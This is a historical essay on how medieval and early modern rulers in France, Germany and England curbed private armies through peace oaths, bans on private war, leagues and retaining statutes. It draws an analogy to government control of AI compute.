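# Disarming nobles and private armies in early modern states, and what it suggests for control of AI computing capacity

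## What it meant to disarm a powerful subject

Between about 1000 and 1860, many rulers in Europe and Asia shared their territory with private armies that answered to a lord, a church, a company or some other subject instead of the ruler. Kings, emperors and shoguns repeatedly tried to break up these forces, pull down the castles that sheltered them and collect their weapons. Some campaigns succeeded, many fell short, and a few set off the wars that the ruler had hoped to avoid. Historians study these campaigns mainly as part of the growth of the modern state. In 2026, some writers on artificial intelligence also drew on them to argue that governments must do to private AI companies what early modern kings did to their nobles.

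That argument raises the questions of how rulers disarmed subjects who were strong enough to resist, and whether the answer helps anyone who wants to take frontier AI compute out of private hands. Compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house those chips. Frontier models are the most capable ones, and training capacity means enough compute, staff and know-how to produce a new model at or near that level. The comparison with castles and cannon is appealing because compute is physical and concentrated in a few firms. Governments can detect, withhold and measure it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and only a few companies could carry out a frontier training run at the time of *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

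Most discussion of private armies starts from the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber defined it as a community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its borders. Other people and institutions may use force only so far as the state permits. Weber argued that such states came about as princes gradually expropriated the "private" holders of power beside them, who owned their own means of war, administration and finance, until no official personally owned the buildings, stores or weapons in his charge.

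Weber was describing the end of a process, and his definition can mislead when applied to the Middle Ages. A medieval king who told his nobles to disband their men was seldom recovering a lost monopoly on legitimate force, since in most places he had never had one. Nobles also regarded private war, meaning fighting between subjects over their own claims, as their lawful right. The historian Susan Reynolds therefore loosened Weber's definition so that the ruler controls legitimate force "more or less successfully" and subjects supply much of it through informal arrangements. John Watts goes further in *Lordship and the State* (2025), arguing that medieval governments were mainly concerned with regulation and left most enforcement to others.

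### Why rulers needed armed nobles

Those others were above all lords. In the early Middle Ages a king or great man commonly gave a follower, his vassal, a grant of land called a fief in return for military service. Sons often took their fathers' places, as Macmillan's *Public Power and Private Relationships*, a textbook chapter, explains, and so the arrangement tended to become permanent. The vassal paid for his district's courts and administration himself, Weber pointed out, and he brought his own equipment and provisions to war, as did the lesser vassals beneath him. This was cheap for the king, but it gave him little control over the vassal. Apart from personal loyalty, he could rely only on being the source of the vassal's honour and title to the land. The alternative in Weber's scheme was an army that the ruler equipped and fed from his own stores, but few medieval kings could pay for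 a large one.

Money later replaced land as the usual bond between lord and follower, but kings still raised troops through their nobles. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) argued that no king could fight a war without the armies of some lords who were also his rivals and his enemies' potential allies. Any weakness at the centre was therefore dangerous, and before the seventeenth century, Tilly wrote, regencies for child kings "reliably produced civil wars". The problem was worse on frontiers. The Percy and Dacre families, who kept armies and castles along England's border with Scotland, threatened the English crown but also shielded it from Scottish invasion.

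Nobles kept the peace as well as fighting wars. Caroline Burt's *King, Lords and Commons in Late Medieval England*, drawing on Christine Carpenter's study of Warwickshire, describes how Richard Beauchamp, earl of Warwick, did this in the early fifteenth century. When landowners in the county fell out, the earl moved quickly to arrange a settlement. In 1407 he made William Bagot accept the loss of a manor in a dispute with William Holt. Lawsuits that might have dragged on for years disappeared between one sitting of the court and the next, which suggests that the parties had settled privately. While the earl was in France fighting for Henry V, his officers crossed the Channel to consult him, and he authorised action at home. In 1406, before he had established control of the county, one of his own associates had murdered a landowner there, and contemporaries complained of roads full of ruffians.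 A king who broke up the earl's following would have needed another way to settle quarrels in Warwickshire.

Watts argues that kings relied on landed lords instead of hiring their own staff because lords already held local power when royal governments began to grow in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Regulating them was easier and much cheaper than building something new, and kings, who were lords themselves, were at ease with ties of protection and service. Tilly emphasizes cost. No monarch could afford a professional staff large enough to reach ordinary subjects, so every European government before the French Revolution ruled partly through local magnates. The tax-funded standing armies that began to appear in the fifteenth century did not end this dependence at once. Watts notes that the French king's new companies bore their commanders' personal emblems.

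Lords in turn depended on rulers for offices, pensions, a share of tax revenue and the standing that came with royal favour. Their position was precarious, since Watts estimates that roughly a quarter of noble families failed in each generation. Rulers could use this dependence to bargain with them.

Historians disagree about how much rulers minded armed nobles. Tilly wrote that disarming the great "stood high on the agenda of every would-be state maker". Watts thinks that kings were often more relaxed about noble power than the institutions that governed in their name, and he reports that historians have abandoned the older view of states as natural enemies of the aristocracy. Tilly's essay was a deliberately bare sketch based mostly on work on France after 1600, and he admitted that it offered almost no evidence, so Watts is the safer source for the Middle Ages. Most medieval kings probably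 objected to particular armed lords more than to armed lordship in general.

### Followers, castles and weapons

A lord's military power rested on armed followers, fortified places and stocks of weapons, and each presented a ruler with a different problem.

Followers mattered most. Some were retainers, men who served a lord in return for a fee, his livery (a badge or uniform) or a promise, and who might fight for him. Others were his tenants and household servants. K. B. McFarlane's work in the 1940s and 1950s showed that retainers were usually gentry, landowners with a stake in their county who often represented it in parliament. This overturned the account of the Victorian historian Charles Plummer, who pictured them as hordes who fought their lord's battles while he shielded their crimes from punishment. Burt reports that later research has broadly supported McFarlane, but that disputes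 could still be extremely violent. If McFarlane was right, the ruler's task was harder than Plummer's account implies, because a king could hang a gang of thugs more easily than he could dissolve relationships among the people who ran the county for him.

Castles, walled towns and fortified houses gave a lord somewhere to shelter his men and store his supplies, and with luck he could hold out there until a larger army ran short of money. But a castle could not be moved, so royal officials could find and inspect it. Rebuilding one after it was demolished took years and a great deal of money.

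Weapons varied more in cost and in how easily they could be hidden. Pikes, bows and swords were cheap to replace and easy to hide, and many fighting men owned their own. Cannon were expensive and conspicuous, so a ruler who wanted to know which subjects could threaten him was wise to count the cannon first.

### Possession, use and command

A ruler who set out to disarm a lord could take away his possession, use or command of armed force. Possession meant holding weapons and fortifications. Use meant the freedom to fight with them in his own cause. Command meant the authority to choose the armed men's officers, send the men to war and order them home. Rulers often took away one of these and left the others.

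Aldric, an invented lord, has a castle above a river crossing, 300 retainers, and an armoury with 400 pikes and six cannon. He is quarrelling with a neighbour over a mill.

Suppose the king takes possession only. His officers cart away the pikes and cannon and knock a hole in the castle wall. Aldric's 300 men still come when he calls, and no law stops him from leading them against the neighbour. He can buy new pikes within a year, though replacing the cannon and repairing the wall will take longer.

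Suppose instead that the king restricts only how Aldric uses his forces. He forbids private war and tells Aldric to let a royal judge decide his claim to the mill. Aldric obeys because the king is strong, but he keeps a full armoury and his men still wear his badge. When the king dies and leaves a child on the throne, Aldric has an army ready within days.

Or the king may take command of the 300 men. He makes them a royal regiment, appoints the captains himself and decides where they march, while Aldric keeps the title of colonel, the castle and the ownership of the guns. The formal change is large, but its practical effect depends on whom the captains obey when the king's orders conflict with Aldric's wishes, and neither man can be sure of that until it happens.

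The political scientist Janice Thomson drew a similar line in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994). She asked whether definitions like Weber's require a state to control the use of violence, the means of violence, or both. She distinguished between who decides what violence is for, who owns the men and equipment, and whether orders or a market allocate them. Privateers show why deciding must be separated from owning, because they were privately owned warships that sailed under a government's authority. The state does both in a modern standing army and neither in the case of pirates.

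Thomson's "decision-making authority" covers both use and command. It helps to separate them because a ban on private war stops Aldric from attacking his neighbour but does not give the king power to send Aldric's men to the frontier. Weber's lecture has the same difficulty. His definition concerns use, and a king could come close to meeting it while his nobles still owned most of the country's weapons, provided they fought only with his permission. His account of how princes expropriated their rivals concerns possession and command. A ruler might gain control over use a century or more before gaining possession and command.

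A disarmament should be judged by whether the ruler took ownership of the weapons, control over their use, or the authority to command them, and by how quickly the lord could have regained what he lost. The same test applies to a data centre. A government could take ownership of the chips, forbid certain training runs on chips that a company still owns, or leave ownership alone and claim the authority to direct the work. The phrase "taking control of compute" could refer to any of these very different policies.

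### The tools

Rulers drew on a fairly small set of methods, and most of them reached only part of what a lord held.

| Tool | How it worked | What it mainly took |
|---|---|---|
| Oath | Nobles swore to spare certain people, or to keep the peace at certain times. | Use |
| Ban | The ruler made private war, or the keeping of retainers, an offence that his courts could punish. | Use, and sometimes command |
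| Licence | The ruler forbade something in general and then allowed it to named people, as when English kings let a lord fortify a house or keep a stated number of retainers beyond the legal limit (a licence to retain). | Little at first, though an old right became a favour that the ruler could withdraw |
| Demolition | The ruler's men pulled down a lord's walls and towers. | Possession |
| Hostage-taking | The ruler kept a lord's family, or the lord himself, close at hand as security for his good behaviour. | Use, through fear |
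| Buy-out | The ruler gave money, office or status in exchange for military power. | Any of the three, depending on the bargain |
| Stronger royal army | The ruler built a force that no lord could hope to beat and that did not need the lords' own men. | Use at first, and later whatever the ruler chose to demand |

Few rulers relied on one method. Tilly describes rulers crushing some magnates, dividing others and buying off the rest with tax exemptions, honorific offices and claims on the treasury, which made a magnate's welfare depend on the regime's survival.

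The strength of the royal army affected how well every other tool worked. A king without a strong army had to enforce his bans through lords who kept retainers themselves, and he could demolish a castle only with the help of other castle-owners. The bishops who tried to restrain noble violence in France around the year 1000 had no army and relied on oaths.

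## Church peace oaths and bans on private war, 989 to 1555

In 989 Gunbald, archbishop of Bordeaux, called his bishops to a meeting at Charroux, an abbey in Aquitaine in south-western France. They issued three rules, translated in the Internet Medieval Sourcebook's *Peace of God* (1996). The rules placed a curse, called an anathema, on anyone who broke into or robbed a church, took a sheep, ox, ass, cow, goat or pig from a peasant or other poor person, or attacked an unarmed clergyman. The anathema cut offenders off from the church unless they made good the harm. Other French councils repeated and extended these rules over the next half-century, and historians call this effort the Peace of God.

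The Peace protected particular people, animals and buildings but left knights free to fight one another. A priest who carried a sword or wore a helmet lost his protection. A lord could still keep soldiers and castles and use them against a neighbour, provided his men left the neighbour's churches and peasants alone. This was a serious restriction because nobles did much of their fighting by destroying the crops, livestock and tools of each other's peasants, as Howard Kaminsky (2002) shows for a later period in *The Noble Feud in the Later Middle Ages*.

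According to *Andrew of Fleury and the Peace League of Bourges* (2024), the bishops also had the armed men of a diocese swear over the relics of saints to keep the peace. A knight who broke this oath therefore insulted the saint as well as the bishop.

From the 1020s bishops added the Truce of God, which forbade fighting on certain days, even between knights. Its supporters came to treat any shedding of Christian blood as a sin. First Things' *Peace of God, Truce of God* quotes a 1054 council at Narbonne as declaring that whoever killed a Christian shed the blood of Christ. In the version Robert Stacey describes in *Age of Chivalry*, knights could attack each other only between Monday morning and Thursday evening, and not at all in Advent or Lent, the weeks before Christmas and Easter. That left fewer than half the days in the year for fighting, about four days a week for some forty weeks.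 Bishops also forbade fighting on saints' days, which numbered as many as 168, according to *Protecting the non combatant* (2025).

The main penalty was excommunication, which shut a person out of the sacraments and, in principle, out of the company of other Christians. A council at Limoges ordered it in 1031 for knights who refused to uphold the truce, as Thomas Gergen (2002) notes in *The Peace of God and its legal practice in the Eleventh Century*. Neither the Peace nor the Truce took away anyone's weapons, so a knight who obeyed both kept his horse, armour and men during the truce and could fight again on Monday.

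### Bourges, 1038

In 1038 Aimon, archbishop of Bourges in central France, raised an army to enforce the peace oath, which no other bishop did in the early phase of the Peace. Most of what historians know about it comes from the monk Andrew of Fleury, who described it in *The Peace League of Bourges* two to five years later.

Aimon and his fellow bishops made everyone aged fifteen or over swear to oppose any breach of the peace, to stay in the pact even if they lost their property, and to take up arms against anyone who abandoned it. Aimon himself swore, over the relics of Saint Stephen, to attack robbers of churches and oppressors of the clergy, and not to let gifts or kinship stop him. Priests took banners from their churches and marched with crowds of laypeople against lords who had broken the oath. At first this worked. Andrew writes that knights fled their strongholds at the news that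 the militia was coming, and that the militia levelled their castles. Eventually only one lord, Odo of Déols, still held out.

Aimon then attacked Beneciacum, the castle of a lord named Steven, whom he accused of ignoring the peace. People from up to fourteen miles around had taken refuge there with their belongings. The militia set fire to the castle, and by Andrew's account more than 1,400 men and women burned to death. Steven survived, and Aimon's men imprisoned him in Bourges. Soon afterwards the archbishop marched against Odo. Aimon's followers saw that they were far outnumbered, so they mounted up to 2,000 commoners on asses, hoping the enemy would take them for knights. The commoners panicked and fled along the river Cher. Andrew writes that so many died there that their bodies formed a bridge for the pursuers.

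Andrew's only figure for the dead is 700 clerics killed in a single valley, and he writes that nobody could count the rest. He wrote soon enough after the battle that he is unlikely to have invented the defeat, but he tells it as God's punishment for the fire at Beneciacum and describes a globe of light falling among Aimon's troops as a warning. A worse fire made the slaughter seem more deserved, so he had reason to exaggerate the deaths in both. His numbers are better evidence of how the campaign horrified a monk at Fleury than of how many people died.

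Aimon's army answered only to him. He had sworn not to let gifts or kinship sway him, but no higher judge could decide whether Steven had really broken the peace, and Andrew blames the attack on Aimon's greed and ambition. Aimon had in effect become another lord with a private army, and Odo's army was stronger than his.

### What the oaths achieved

Historians disagree about nearly everything about the Peace. Geoffrey Koziol says in *Writing The Peace of God* that, depending on which historian one reads, it was either one of the most important movements of the Middle Ages or not a movement at all. He blames this partly on specialisation, since most scholars of the Peace study the few decades when it first appeared and a single kind of source.

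Historians who see the Peace of God as a popular movement rely heavily on Raoul Glaber, a monk and chronicler of the time. Glaber wrote that, after years of disaster, bishops and abbots in Aquitaine gathered the whole people around the bodies of saints. *The Peace of God*, a collection of essays edited by Thomas Head and Richard Landes and first published in 1992, revived this view, and its publisher still describes the Peace as "perhaps history's earliest mass peace movement".

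Dominique Barthélemy thinks little about the peace councils was new. He compares them with earlier councils and finds that bishops had been issuing such decrees, displaying relics and threatening curses since late antiquity. According to Gergen, he accepts only two things as new, the intensity of the condemnation at the peace ceremonies and the offer of forgiveness for sins. In *The Peace of God and Bishops at War in the Gallic Lands* (2010) he turns to the bishops, several of whom were warlike and traded in church offices. He asks why historians so often quote Glaber's praise of the peace pacts and so seldom quote the contemporary criticism of Aimon. Bourges fits his argument well, though a warlike archbishop could still have led a movement that ordinary people believed in.

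Judged by how much fighting followed, the Peace looks like a failure. In *Pax et Justitia* (1982), a study of the German lands, Udo Heyn finds that conflict continued after edicts banning violence at certain times. It declined only when people turned from the ideal of peace to the practical work of keeping order and settling disputes in court. Stacey gives more weight to the long-term effects, arguing that the Peace and Truce contributed a great deal to the laws of war in western Europe by setting out a fairly consistent list of people whom soldiers must not harm.

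Gergen found examples of the rules in use in the letters of Lambert, bishop of Arras from 1093 to 1115. When an officer of Countess Clementia of Flanders robbed pilgrims returning from Rome, Lambert excommunicated him, asked the countess to deal with him "according to the peace", and threatened to put the whole castle under a church ban if the pilgrims did not get their goods back. In another letter he gave a castellan, the keeper of a castle, fifteen days to return what he had taken from people sheltering in a churchyard. At Béziers, in the south, a man named Pierre Riculf confessed to a murder on a Friday in Advent, when the Truce was in force. The clergy sentenced him to seven years' exile, which he escaped by giving them land.

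Gergen also sees the influence of the 989 rules in charters from Charroux itself, in which nobles returned stolen land and goods to the abbey. Around 1050, for instance, Audebert de Rochemeaux gave up his claims to a stretch of river and a wood and accepted excommunication for anyone who took them back. Gergen admits that the charters never cite the rules. He infers their influence from the place, the date, the bishops who witnessed one of the documents and the close match between the offences and the rules. The inference is weak, because if Barthélemy is right, monks had been recovering stolen property under threat of a curse long before 989. The letters from Arras are much better evidence. They show that by about 1100 a bishop could treat the Peace as law, at least where a countess was willing to back him.

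### The French kings' ordinances

Lambert wrote to the countess because the officer served her. From the thirteenth century the kings of France, who had their own judges and soldiers, took up the bishops' work. Louis IX (reigned 1226–1270) inherited many of his ideas and methods from the Peace and Truce of God, according to Justine Firnhaber-Baker's *From God's Peace to the King's Order* (2006). His successors, especially Philip IV and John II, relied less on religion and more on new theories of kingship.

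The surviving texts support much less than the claim, long taught in French schools, that Louis IX abolished private war. Emmanuel Vernier, in *Violence privée, violence publique*, found the claim in his own school notebook. In October 1245 Louis ordered one of his bailiffs, or district governors, to make everyone at war in his district accept a five-year truce, evidently with a crusade in mind. In January 1257 he informed the people of the diocese of Le Puy that he had forbidden all wars in the kingdom, along with arson and the disturbance of ploughing. The supposed general law of 1245 comes from Eusèbe-Jacob de Laurière, who published the kings' ordinances in 1723. Vernier, following the nineteenth-century scholar Paul Viollet, thinks Laurière combined two different texts.

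The royal judge Philippe de Beaumanoir described a forty-day truce in 1283. A noble's war automatically drew in his relatives, and enemies sometimes killed or crippled men who did not know that a quarrel had begun. Under the truce, the people involved in the original clash could fight at once, but nobody could touch their relatives for forty days. A man who killed one of those relatives in that time faced hanging. Judges could also impose an *assurement*, a guarantee of safety that one party demanded and the other had to give. Beaumanoir credits King Louis with requiring counts and barons to impose a truce or an assurement as soon as they learned of a fight or a threat, even if neither side had asked for one. These rules preserved the right to make war but let judges delay or stop particular wars.

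Custom also set rules for the fighting. Kaminsky explains that a lord began his war with a formal challenge stating which of his rights the other man had violated. He was supposed to damage his opponent's property but spare people and houses. When the two made peace, they ate or drank together, and neither could sue over anything done during the war. Lords often ignored these limits, but a king who banned private war was still taking away something his nobles regarded as their property.

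On 31 December 1311 Philip IV prohibited all private war in an order to his officers in Vermandois, Amiens and Senlis, and declared that the nobles' custom of waging it was really a corruption. Three years later leagues of nobles, townsmen and clergy rose against the growth of royal jurisdiction. In 1315 Philip's son Louis X granted charters that restored the old right of war to the nobles of Burgundy, Amiens and Vermandois, subject to an inquiry into what the custom had been under Louis IX. In 1339 Philip VI wanted the allegiance of the nobles of Gascony, where the English king was his rival, so he confirmed that they could wage war on each other after a proper challenge. John II banned private war even in peacetime in October 1361 and reversed himself in December 1363. Kings banned private war when they felt strong, but allowed it again when they needed the nobles' support.

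Enforcement was also inconsistent. Around 1360 Bouchart de Vendôme attacked the lord of Loigny while the king was at war with England. Royal officials repeatedly ordered him to stop, but he ignored them. When both men tired of fighting, they asked for a pardon, and in 1361 the king granted it without penalty. Jourdain de l'Isle, a Gascon lord whom officials accused of murder, rape and abduction, answered that he had done it all in war and that this was the custom of his country. He was hanged, but for violating a royal safeguard, the king's promise to protect a particular person or place. Kaminsky guesses at the extent of noble warfare from the nearly 54,000 royal pardons that survive for 1302 to 1568 in a single archive, but kings pardoned many other kinds of crime, so the total cannot show how common noble warfare was.

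Historians used to present the ordinances as a story of steady progress. Aryeh Graboïs saw them as the end of a development that began with the Peace of God and became a royal programme in the twelfth century. Raymond Cazelles instead treated them as unconnected responses to passing emergencies. Firnhaber-Baker disagrees with both. The ordinances appeared over more than a century, during which eight kings reigned, and some of these kings consciously built on what earlier kings had done. But their reasons for wanting peace kept changing, and she finds no consistent programme behind the ordinances.

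The court records led her to a similar conclusion. Her *Violence and the State in Languedoc, 1250–1400* (2014) identifies nearly a hundred wars in Languedoc and the Auvergne, and others must have left no trace in the royal archives. Lords, churchmen and towns fought over inheritances, castles, heiresses and the right to collect taxes. Her *Techniques of seigneurial war in the fourteenth century* (2010) shows that most of them could not afford the siege engines, artillery and large infantry forces of a royal army, so an attack on a castle usually lasted a few hours or days. Royal officers often intervened. They sometimes prosecuted, citing the ordinances as one argument among several, but much of the time they negotiated a settlement that recognised the lords' own powers, and many lords cooperated.

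According to Medieval News' *Study reveals how small wars were fought in medieval France* (2009), she concludes that French kings neither intended nor were able to monopolize legitimate force, but that they gained lasting power by supplying courts and officials nobles could use to settle their quarrels. An unenforceable ban could still be useful to the kings because it gave a royal officer a reason to step into a local war and offer his services. The nobles kept their castles, which French kings did not demolish systematically until after 1600.

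### Germany's public peace and the Swabian League

Emperors had even less power to impose peace than French kings. The Holy Roman Empire, which covered much of central Europe, consisted of hundreds of princes, bishops, nobles and self-governing cities, known as Estates, who ran their own territories. German nobles claimed the same right of feud as French ones, and the historian Otto Brunner argued in 1939 that feuding was a regulated and lawful way to defend one's rights. Case studies in *Putting the Violence Back in the Late Medieval German Feud* suggest that Brunner's followers made feuding sound more orderly than it was. The cases include a good deal of violence between nobles and sexual violence against women who had no part in the quarrel.

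In 1495 the imperial diet, the assembly of the Estates, approved a Perpetual Public Peace at Worms. The peace required Estates to settle their conflicts by negotiation instead of arms. An Estate that attacked another lost its own protection under the peace, so others could lawfully use force against it. The diet also created the Chamber Court to hear the Estates' disputes. But the emperor, Maximilian I, could not enforce the peace alone, so groups of Estates had to do it together (Christopher Close, *The Swabian League and the Politics of Alliance (1488–1534)*, 2021).

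The most effective of these groups, the Swabian League, already existed. Twenty-six cities and scores of nobles in southern Germany had formed it in 1488 with Emperor Friedrich III, who joined as lord of his Austrian lands and so had the same standing as any other member. Members swore to help each other against attack, and each pledged a fixed sum to a common treasury. If a member under attack asked for help and the members agreed that the case deserved it, they paid their shares and the League hired troops. From 1500 a council of twenty-one, with seven seats each for the cities, the lesser nobles and the princes, decided by majority. The League also had its own court for quarrels between members.

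Germany had long had peace leagues, but they did not always produce peace. In 1449 and 1450 a league of princes and a league made up mostly of cities fought each other in a series of regional feuds. The Swabian League avoided this by putting cities, nobles and princes into one body in which any two groups could outvote the third. Small members got protection from powerful neighbours, and princes got an accepted way to lead a region, so both had reasons to pay. Members could revise the treaty at each renewal, and it grew from 24 articles in 1488 to 112 in 1522.

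The League could enforce what the emperor could not because its members had promised money in advance and agreed to accept a majority vote. Many of them also lived close enough to the offender to have suffered from him. An emperor who wanted to punish a knight had to find money and persuade the knight's neighbours to help. The League's decisions also carried more authority than a single prince's because lesser nobles sat on the council that made them. Even so, the larger and smaller members argued constantly about who should pay for the League's wars.

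Two campaigns in 1523 showed that such combinations of Estates could defeat lesser nobles. The first ended the revolt of Franz von Sickingen, the most powerful of the imperial knights. An association of knights had made him its captain just as he was about to start a feud, and most contemporaries suspected that the two events were connected, according to a historian quoted on the education website Landesbildungsserver Baden-Württemberg. In August 1522 he attacked the archbishop of Trier but failed to take the city. The archbishop, the landgrave of Hesse and the elector of the Palatinate chased him to his castle at Landstuhl and wrecked its defences with superior firepower, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Knights' Revolt*. He surrendered on 7 May 1523 and died of his wounds.

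Those three princes had formed a separate alliance, although Hesse also belonged to the Swabian League. The League's own army marched through Franconia that summer and destroyed more than twenty castles belonging to knights it accused of feuding or of sheltering men who did. Its members could afford artillery and thousands of infantry, and no single knight's castle could hold out against them for long.

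The public peace was harder on knights than on princes. Knights lost castles as well as the freedom to feud, while the princes who punished them kept their own troops and fortresses. The League also served its members' interests in ways that had little to do with private war, such as fighting rebellious peasants in 1525. The Reformation then divided its members over whether religious disputes fell under its authority, and the League dissolved in 1534.

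In 1555 the diet at Augsburg gave the Empire a more permanent arrangement by making its regional circles responsible for enforcing the public peace. The diet had begun to group territories into these circles in 1500, and there were ten by 1512. Each circle raised troops from its members under a commander, usually a leading prince, and could call on neighbouring circles when an offender was too strong for it. A territory belonged to its circle because of where it lay, so it could not leave the way Strasbourg had left the Swabian League in 1512.

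## England: limiting the lords' retainers, 1390 to 1628

English nobles had no lawful right to make war on one another, so kings had no such right to abolish. Complaints were about the lords' followers. By the late fourteenth century many lords were giving badges and robes to men who did not live in their households, and some of these men used a lord's name to frighten juries. Contemporaries called this maintenance, which meant backing another person's lawsuit with money or threats. McKelvie (2012), in *The Legality of Bastard Feudalism*, traced the laws parliament passed against it and found 334 cases in the court records between 1390 and 1520.

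The Commons, whose members came from the same families as the local justices, pressed for these laws. In 1377 parliament banned liveries given for maintenance. The statute, in the translation printed by the Ames Foundation, describes people "of small revenue" who handed out hats and charged the wearers up to double the hats' value, on the understanding that they would all support one another's quarrels. When the Commons complained again in 1384, the king's uncle John of Gaunt, duke of Lancaster, replied that he could discipline his own men and that no statute was needed. Four years later the Commons asked for badges to be abolished. The lords offered to punish offenders but would not give up the badges, and Richard II postponed the question until the next parliament.

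### The statutes

Richard's ordinance of May 1390 was a compromise. Only great lords, down to the senior knights called bannerets, could give "company livery". A knight or esquire could receive it only if he lived in the household or had signed a contract to serve for life in peace and war. Archers and other men of lower rank could receive it only if they lived in the household. A lord also had to dismiss any follower who interfered in lawsuits. McKelvie gives the penalties as a fine of £100 for the lord and a year in prison for the wearer. The ordinance set no limit on numbers, so a duke could keep as many knights as he could afford on these terms.

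Hardly any prosecutions followed. In 1399 Henry IV deposed Richard, whose Cheshire archers had made the royal badge hated. The new king's first parliament barred lords from giving badges to any knight, esquire or yeoman (a small farmer ranking below the gentry), and allowed the king's knights to wear his badge only in his presence. A statute of 1406 fined lords 100 shillings (£5) for each man to whom they illegally gave livery, fined the wearer 40 shillings, and promised half the money to anyone who brought the case.

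Edward IV's statute of 1468 went much further, because it also covered men who served a lord under a contract, an oath or a promise without wearing his livery. A lord could now keep only household servants, officers such as estate stewards, and lawyers. He could no longer retain knights for life, as Richard II had allowed. Lord and retainer each owed £5 for every month that an illegal arrangement lasted. But parliament added a clause protecting fees paid for advice or "lawful service", and the Ames Foundation's editor asks in a footnote whether that clause cancels the statute. William, Lord Hastings, one of Edward's closest companions, went on signing contracts with retainers under the clause. The historian Michael Hicks thinks Hastings was a special case, since his following was in effect the king's.

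Henry VII won the crown in battle in 1485 and could not count on his subjects' loyalty. A statute of 1487 therefore made it illegal for anyone else to retain the king's officers and tenants, who could assemble in livery only at his command. Royal officers who failed to turn out for war lost their grants. These rules were meant more to protect the king's following than to reduce anyone else's.

The last and most detailed statute, in 1504, confirmed the earlier ones and tried to get around local juries that would not convict. Offenders could now be called before the Star Chamber, a court of the king's councillors, even if nobody had complained. Jurors who concealed offences faced fines. The statute also exempted anyone who retained men with the king's signed and sealed permission. Henry had probably given such permissions before, and this clause settled their status under the older laws. Parliament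 passed the act only for Henry's lifetime, but the earlier statutes stayed in force, and his successors went on licensing exceptions to them.

### Lord Bergavenny's fine

In 1507 the court of King's Bench fined George Neville, Lord Bergavenny, £70,650 for illegal retaining, at the statutory rate of £5 a man each month for 471 men over thirty months. The fine was more than the capital value of all his English estates. Nobody expected him to pay it in full, but it gave the king power over him. Bergavenny kept his title, but he had to give a bond, a promise to forfeit money if he broke its terms, that he would not enter Kent, Surrey, Sussex or Hampshire, where he had raised his following, without royal permission.

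Most of the people accused of giving livery were gentry, and most of those who took it were yeomen, although historians once treated this case as the best proof that Henry VII set out to crush the nobility. Henry's reign accounts for more than a third of the cases McKelvie found, but only three peers (Bergavenny, Lord Grey of Wilton and the earl of Shrewsbury) faced charges under him, compared with nine under Edward IV. The comparison makes Henry look slightly more lenient towards peers than he was, because there were fewer of them to accuse. Thirty years of civil war had killed many nobles, and four of the twenty surviving peers were children when he came to the throne.

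The way kings treated the accused is better evidence. Few defendants paid a fine, and those who came to court usually bought a pardon instead. Edward IV wrote to his chief justice to stop cases against men he favoured, including the dukes of Norfolk and Suffolk after they had helped him regain the throne in 1471. Sir Nicholas Stukeley sat on a commission to look into illegal livery in 1448 and was charged with it himself in 1452. Gentlemen charged with the offence went on serving as justices of the peace. Henry VII still needed such men's followers in 1491, when he feared a French invasion and ordered seventeen men to raise troops in Warwickshire. Five of the seventeen had faced charges of illegal livery two years earlier.

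Henry seems to have imposed the heaviest fines on a few people he distrusted. James Stanley, bishop of Ely and a member of one of the most powerful families in the north-west, was fined £145,610, twice as much as Bergavenny, and his retainers owed another £58,644. According to the historian Sean Cunningham, these unpayable sums let Henry control the Stanleys and their chief servants through smaller debts, with the full penalty as a threat.

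That was harsh, and historians have argued about whether it was also unjust. Geoffrey Elton claimed in 1958 that Henry did not deserve his reputation for greed. Cooper (1959), in *Henry VII's Last Years Reconsidered*, replied that Elton might have shown that Henry's actions were legal, but not that they were just. Cooper's point is persuasive, but it does not support the old view that Henry was an enemy of the nobility, since he could treat individual lords unfairly while relying on the rest. Contemporaries may have cared less about the Bergavenny case than later historians did. James Ross, who has studied it closely, found no mention of the fine in the chronicles or letters of the time.

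Henry VIII, who succeeded his father in 1509, cancelled what remained of the debt, pardoned Bergavenny and restored him to the royal council. In August 1512, during a war against France, he gave Bergavenny a licence to retain as many men as possible in the same four counties that Henry VII had closed to him. Bergavenny joined the invasion of France the next year and helped capture Tournai. Ross compared the names of the soldiers Bergavenny took with those of the men he had illegally retained and found no overlap. Most of the soldiers were his tenants. If other lords recruited in the same way, the retaining laws did not restrict the main source of a nobleman's soldiers, the tenants on his land.

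### Licences to retain

Few licences survive from before the 1540s. Sir Thomas Lovell, one of Henry VII's ministers, had one that is now lost, but a list of 1508 names the 1,365 men he kept under it. From 1541 clerks recorded licences regularly in the patent rolls, the government's file copies of its public letters. McKelvie studied the 138 licences entered between 1541 and 1585, and nearly all stated how many extra men the holder could keep.

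| Monarch | Licences | For 100 men | For 200 men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry VIII (from 1541) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Edward VI (1547–1553) | 67 | 23 | 2 |
| Mary I (1553–1558) | 40 | 8 | 3 |
| Elizabeth I (to 1585) | 25 | 6 | 0 |

No one received permission for more than 200 men, and most licence holders could keep far fewer. Four of the 138 licences had nothing to do with lordship. One let the royal brewer employ twelve foreigners, and another let a London felt-maker hire three more foreign craftsmen to teach their trade.

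Almost a quarter of the licences date from a single day. On 12 April 1550 the government of Edward VI, who was twelve, licensed 31 men, including the whole royal council. The king wrote in his journal that they could keep 2,340 retainers between them, an average of about 75 each. John Dudley, then earl of Warwick and later duke of Northumberland, dominated the council. He had helped to overthrow the king's uncle, the duke of Somerset, in the autumn of 1549, after a summer of popular revolts. Dudley's biographer David Loades sees the licences as a way of dealing quickly with any new revolt. That explanation fits the date, but some of the licences also marked rank. The chief justice of the common pleas, who had no obvious need for fighting men, received a licence for forty in 1550. Somerset received one for 200 in June, two months after he returned to the council.

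These numbers were small beside the armies the crown raised. Henry VIII took between 36,000 and 48,000 soldiers to capture Boulogne in 1544, and about 15,000 Englishmen fought the Scots at Pinkie in 1547. All the men licensed on 12 April 1550 would have made up less than a sixth of the Pinkie army. They might have put down a riot in one county or guarded a minister's house, but the crown could not have fought a foreign war with them.

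Dudley's government came closer to having a standing army between 1550 and 1552, when it paid for bands of armed horsemen and put them under trusted nobles. The king's journal lists thirteen such nobles in December 1550, all of whom already had licences to retain. The government disbanded the horsemen in 1552 because it could not afford them. Licensed retainers cost the crown nothing, since their lords paid them.

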